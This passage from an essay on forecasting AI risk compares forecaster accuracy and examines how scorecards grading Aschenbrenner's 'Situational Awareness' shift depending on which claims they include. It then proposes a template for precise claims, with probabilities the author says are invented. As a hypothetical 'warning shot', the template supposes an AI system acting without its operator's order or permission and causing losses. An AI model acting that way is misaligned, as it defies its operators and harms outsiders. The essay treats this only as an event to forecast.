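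Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend baseline.

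The institute wanted to learn whether people who forecast the near future well also share a view of long-term dangers. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions measure individual skill poorly and many of them are related. Still, the results don't support a claim that the more accurate forecasters were either more or less worried about AI.

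In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

The settled questions covered technical progress, energy and weapons, so they do not test predictions about whether warning shots occur or governments respond. More will settle in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming one person as the judge makes the outcome easy to determine, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as AI progress.

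### What the "Situational Awareness" scorecards count

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. The essay predicted AGI by 2027, enormous spending on computing, and a US government project to take over the most advanced AI work. It is too recent to count among the old claims, but several people have graded it, and their results depend heavily on which of its predictions they included.

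Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, graded eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions as of June 2026. Three were on track: AI outdoing college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in computing power and efficiency, and a surge in investment. The prediction that freely available models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead was wrong. The other four were open or too early to judge. Excluding those four, Aschenbrenner's score is three out of four.

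Edison also discussed two claims but left them out of the table. AI revenue was behind the predicted pace, and progress had not felt like the shocking leap the essay described. If both count as misses, the tally is three out of six.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) also examines the political claims. By May 2026 the leading AI companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coalition to develop AGI, and export controls had loosened, though Aschenbrenner expected them to tighten. Adding these as four more misses makes the tally three out of ten. That is too harsh, since some of the political deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade. Still, the share of correct claims falls from 75% to 30% even though none of the individual grades changed.

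Edison admits to this selection effect, writing that "the predictions easiest to grade are the ones that were most concrete". The omitted claims can be the most important. Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down AI companies and start a government project depended on a race between the United States and China. Harris (2026) published another evaluation, *How did Leopold do*, and added a section on this race after agreeing with a reader who objected that the evaluation neglected it.

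The scorecards are not independent judgments. Harris left the substantive analysis to the AI model Claude. Edison also did much of the research with Claude, and relied partly on Harris's evaluation and an earlier audit.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* attributes the uneven record to subject matter, since investment and computing power follow fairly regular trends while elections, changes of government and alliances do not. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had a similarly uneven record. If this explanation is right, a writer's success with claims about technology should add little to our confidence in the same writer's claims about governments. A scorecard should therefore report claims about technology and society separately. It should also list every claim that could not be graded.

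Edison's scorecard states in advance what would change each verdict, which is worth copying. The verdict on the claim about freely available models would go from "wrong" back to "open" if, for example, those models fell more than about 18 months behind the best closed models for two generations in a row. One commenter thought "wrong" was already too strong, because the best models were still closed. Since the condition is written down, Edison and the commenter can at least agree on what future evidence would matter.

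### A template for a claim made today

Someone making a prediction now can state everything that scorers have to reconstruct for older predictions. Some claims are already precise. For example, the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment* sets a deadline for one kind of warning shot, and 16 forecasters had together given it a 7.9% chance.

A claim also needs a judge for cases that no official source settles. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to rule on such questions. The forecaster can also record an AI model's prediction on the same day as a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on a test of forecasting ability, though the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024.

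The probabilities and thresholds below are invented. Each claim has nested lenient, middle and strict versions.

| Item | Warning shot | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| Loose claim | "There will be a serious warning shot soon." | "The United States will act before it is too late." |
| Event (middle version) | An AI system takes an action that its operator neither ordered nor allowed, and outsiders lose at least $10 million | A federal law in force lets an agency block the release of an AI model on safety grounds |
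| Lenient version | $1 million | The law places any binding safety duty on AI developers |
| Strict version | $100 million | Developers need the agency's approval before every major release |
| Deadline | The action and the loss both occur from January 1, 2027, to December 31, 2029 | The day before anyone can freely download a model that breaks into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, unaided, in at least half its attempts |
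| Condition | None | Such a model appears by December 31, 2029; otherwise the claim is void |
| Evidence | A court ruling, an official inquiry or the operator's written admission, published by the end of 2030 | The text of the law and a published test of the model |
| Fallback judges | Five people: two from each camp and one whom both accept | The same five |
| Claimant's probabilities (lenient, middle, strict) | 80%, 60%, 25% | 50%, 30%, 10% |
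| Rival's probabilities | 40%, 20%, 5% | 25%, 10%, 2% |
| Baselines | Losses continue at the 2024–2026 rate; an AI model's forecast | Congress passes no such law; an AI model's forecast |
| When the chance is highest | One fifth of the total hazard in 2027, three tenths in 2028, half in 2029 | Not needed, because the deadline depends on AI capability |
| Links to other claims | Faster AI progress makes a loss more likely | Faster progress brings the deadline closer; a large loss may hasten a law |
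| What the result can't show | Whether the event alarmed anyone | Whether a government that failed to act had enough time |
| Next check | December 2027 | December 2027 |

A forecaster who also wants to predict how people will react, or whether the government will have had enough time, should write separate claims.

Before anything happens, both sides can already see how much each outcome would count.

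| Strictest version that comes true | Warning shot | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 1 for the rival | 1.5 to 1 for the rival |
| Lenient | Even | 1.3 to 1 for the claimant |
| Middle | 2.3 to 1 for the claimant | 2.5 to 1 for the claimant |
| Strict | 5 to 1 for the claimant | 5 to 1 for the claimant |

If the loss is between $10 million and $100 million, the ratio favors the claimant by 2.3 to 1, because the claimant gave that range 60% − 25% = 35% and the rival gave it 20% − 5% = 15%. If Congress passes nothing in time, the ratio favors the rival by only 1.5 to 1, because the claimant gave that outcome about even odds. Two people who want a clearer answer from the response claim should choose, before they know whether Congress will act, a version on which they disagree more.
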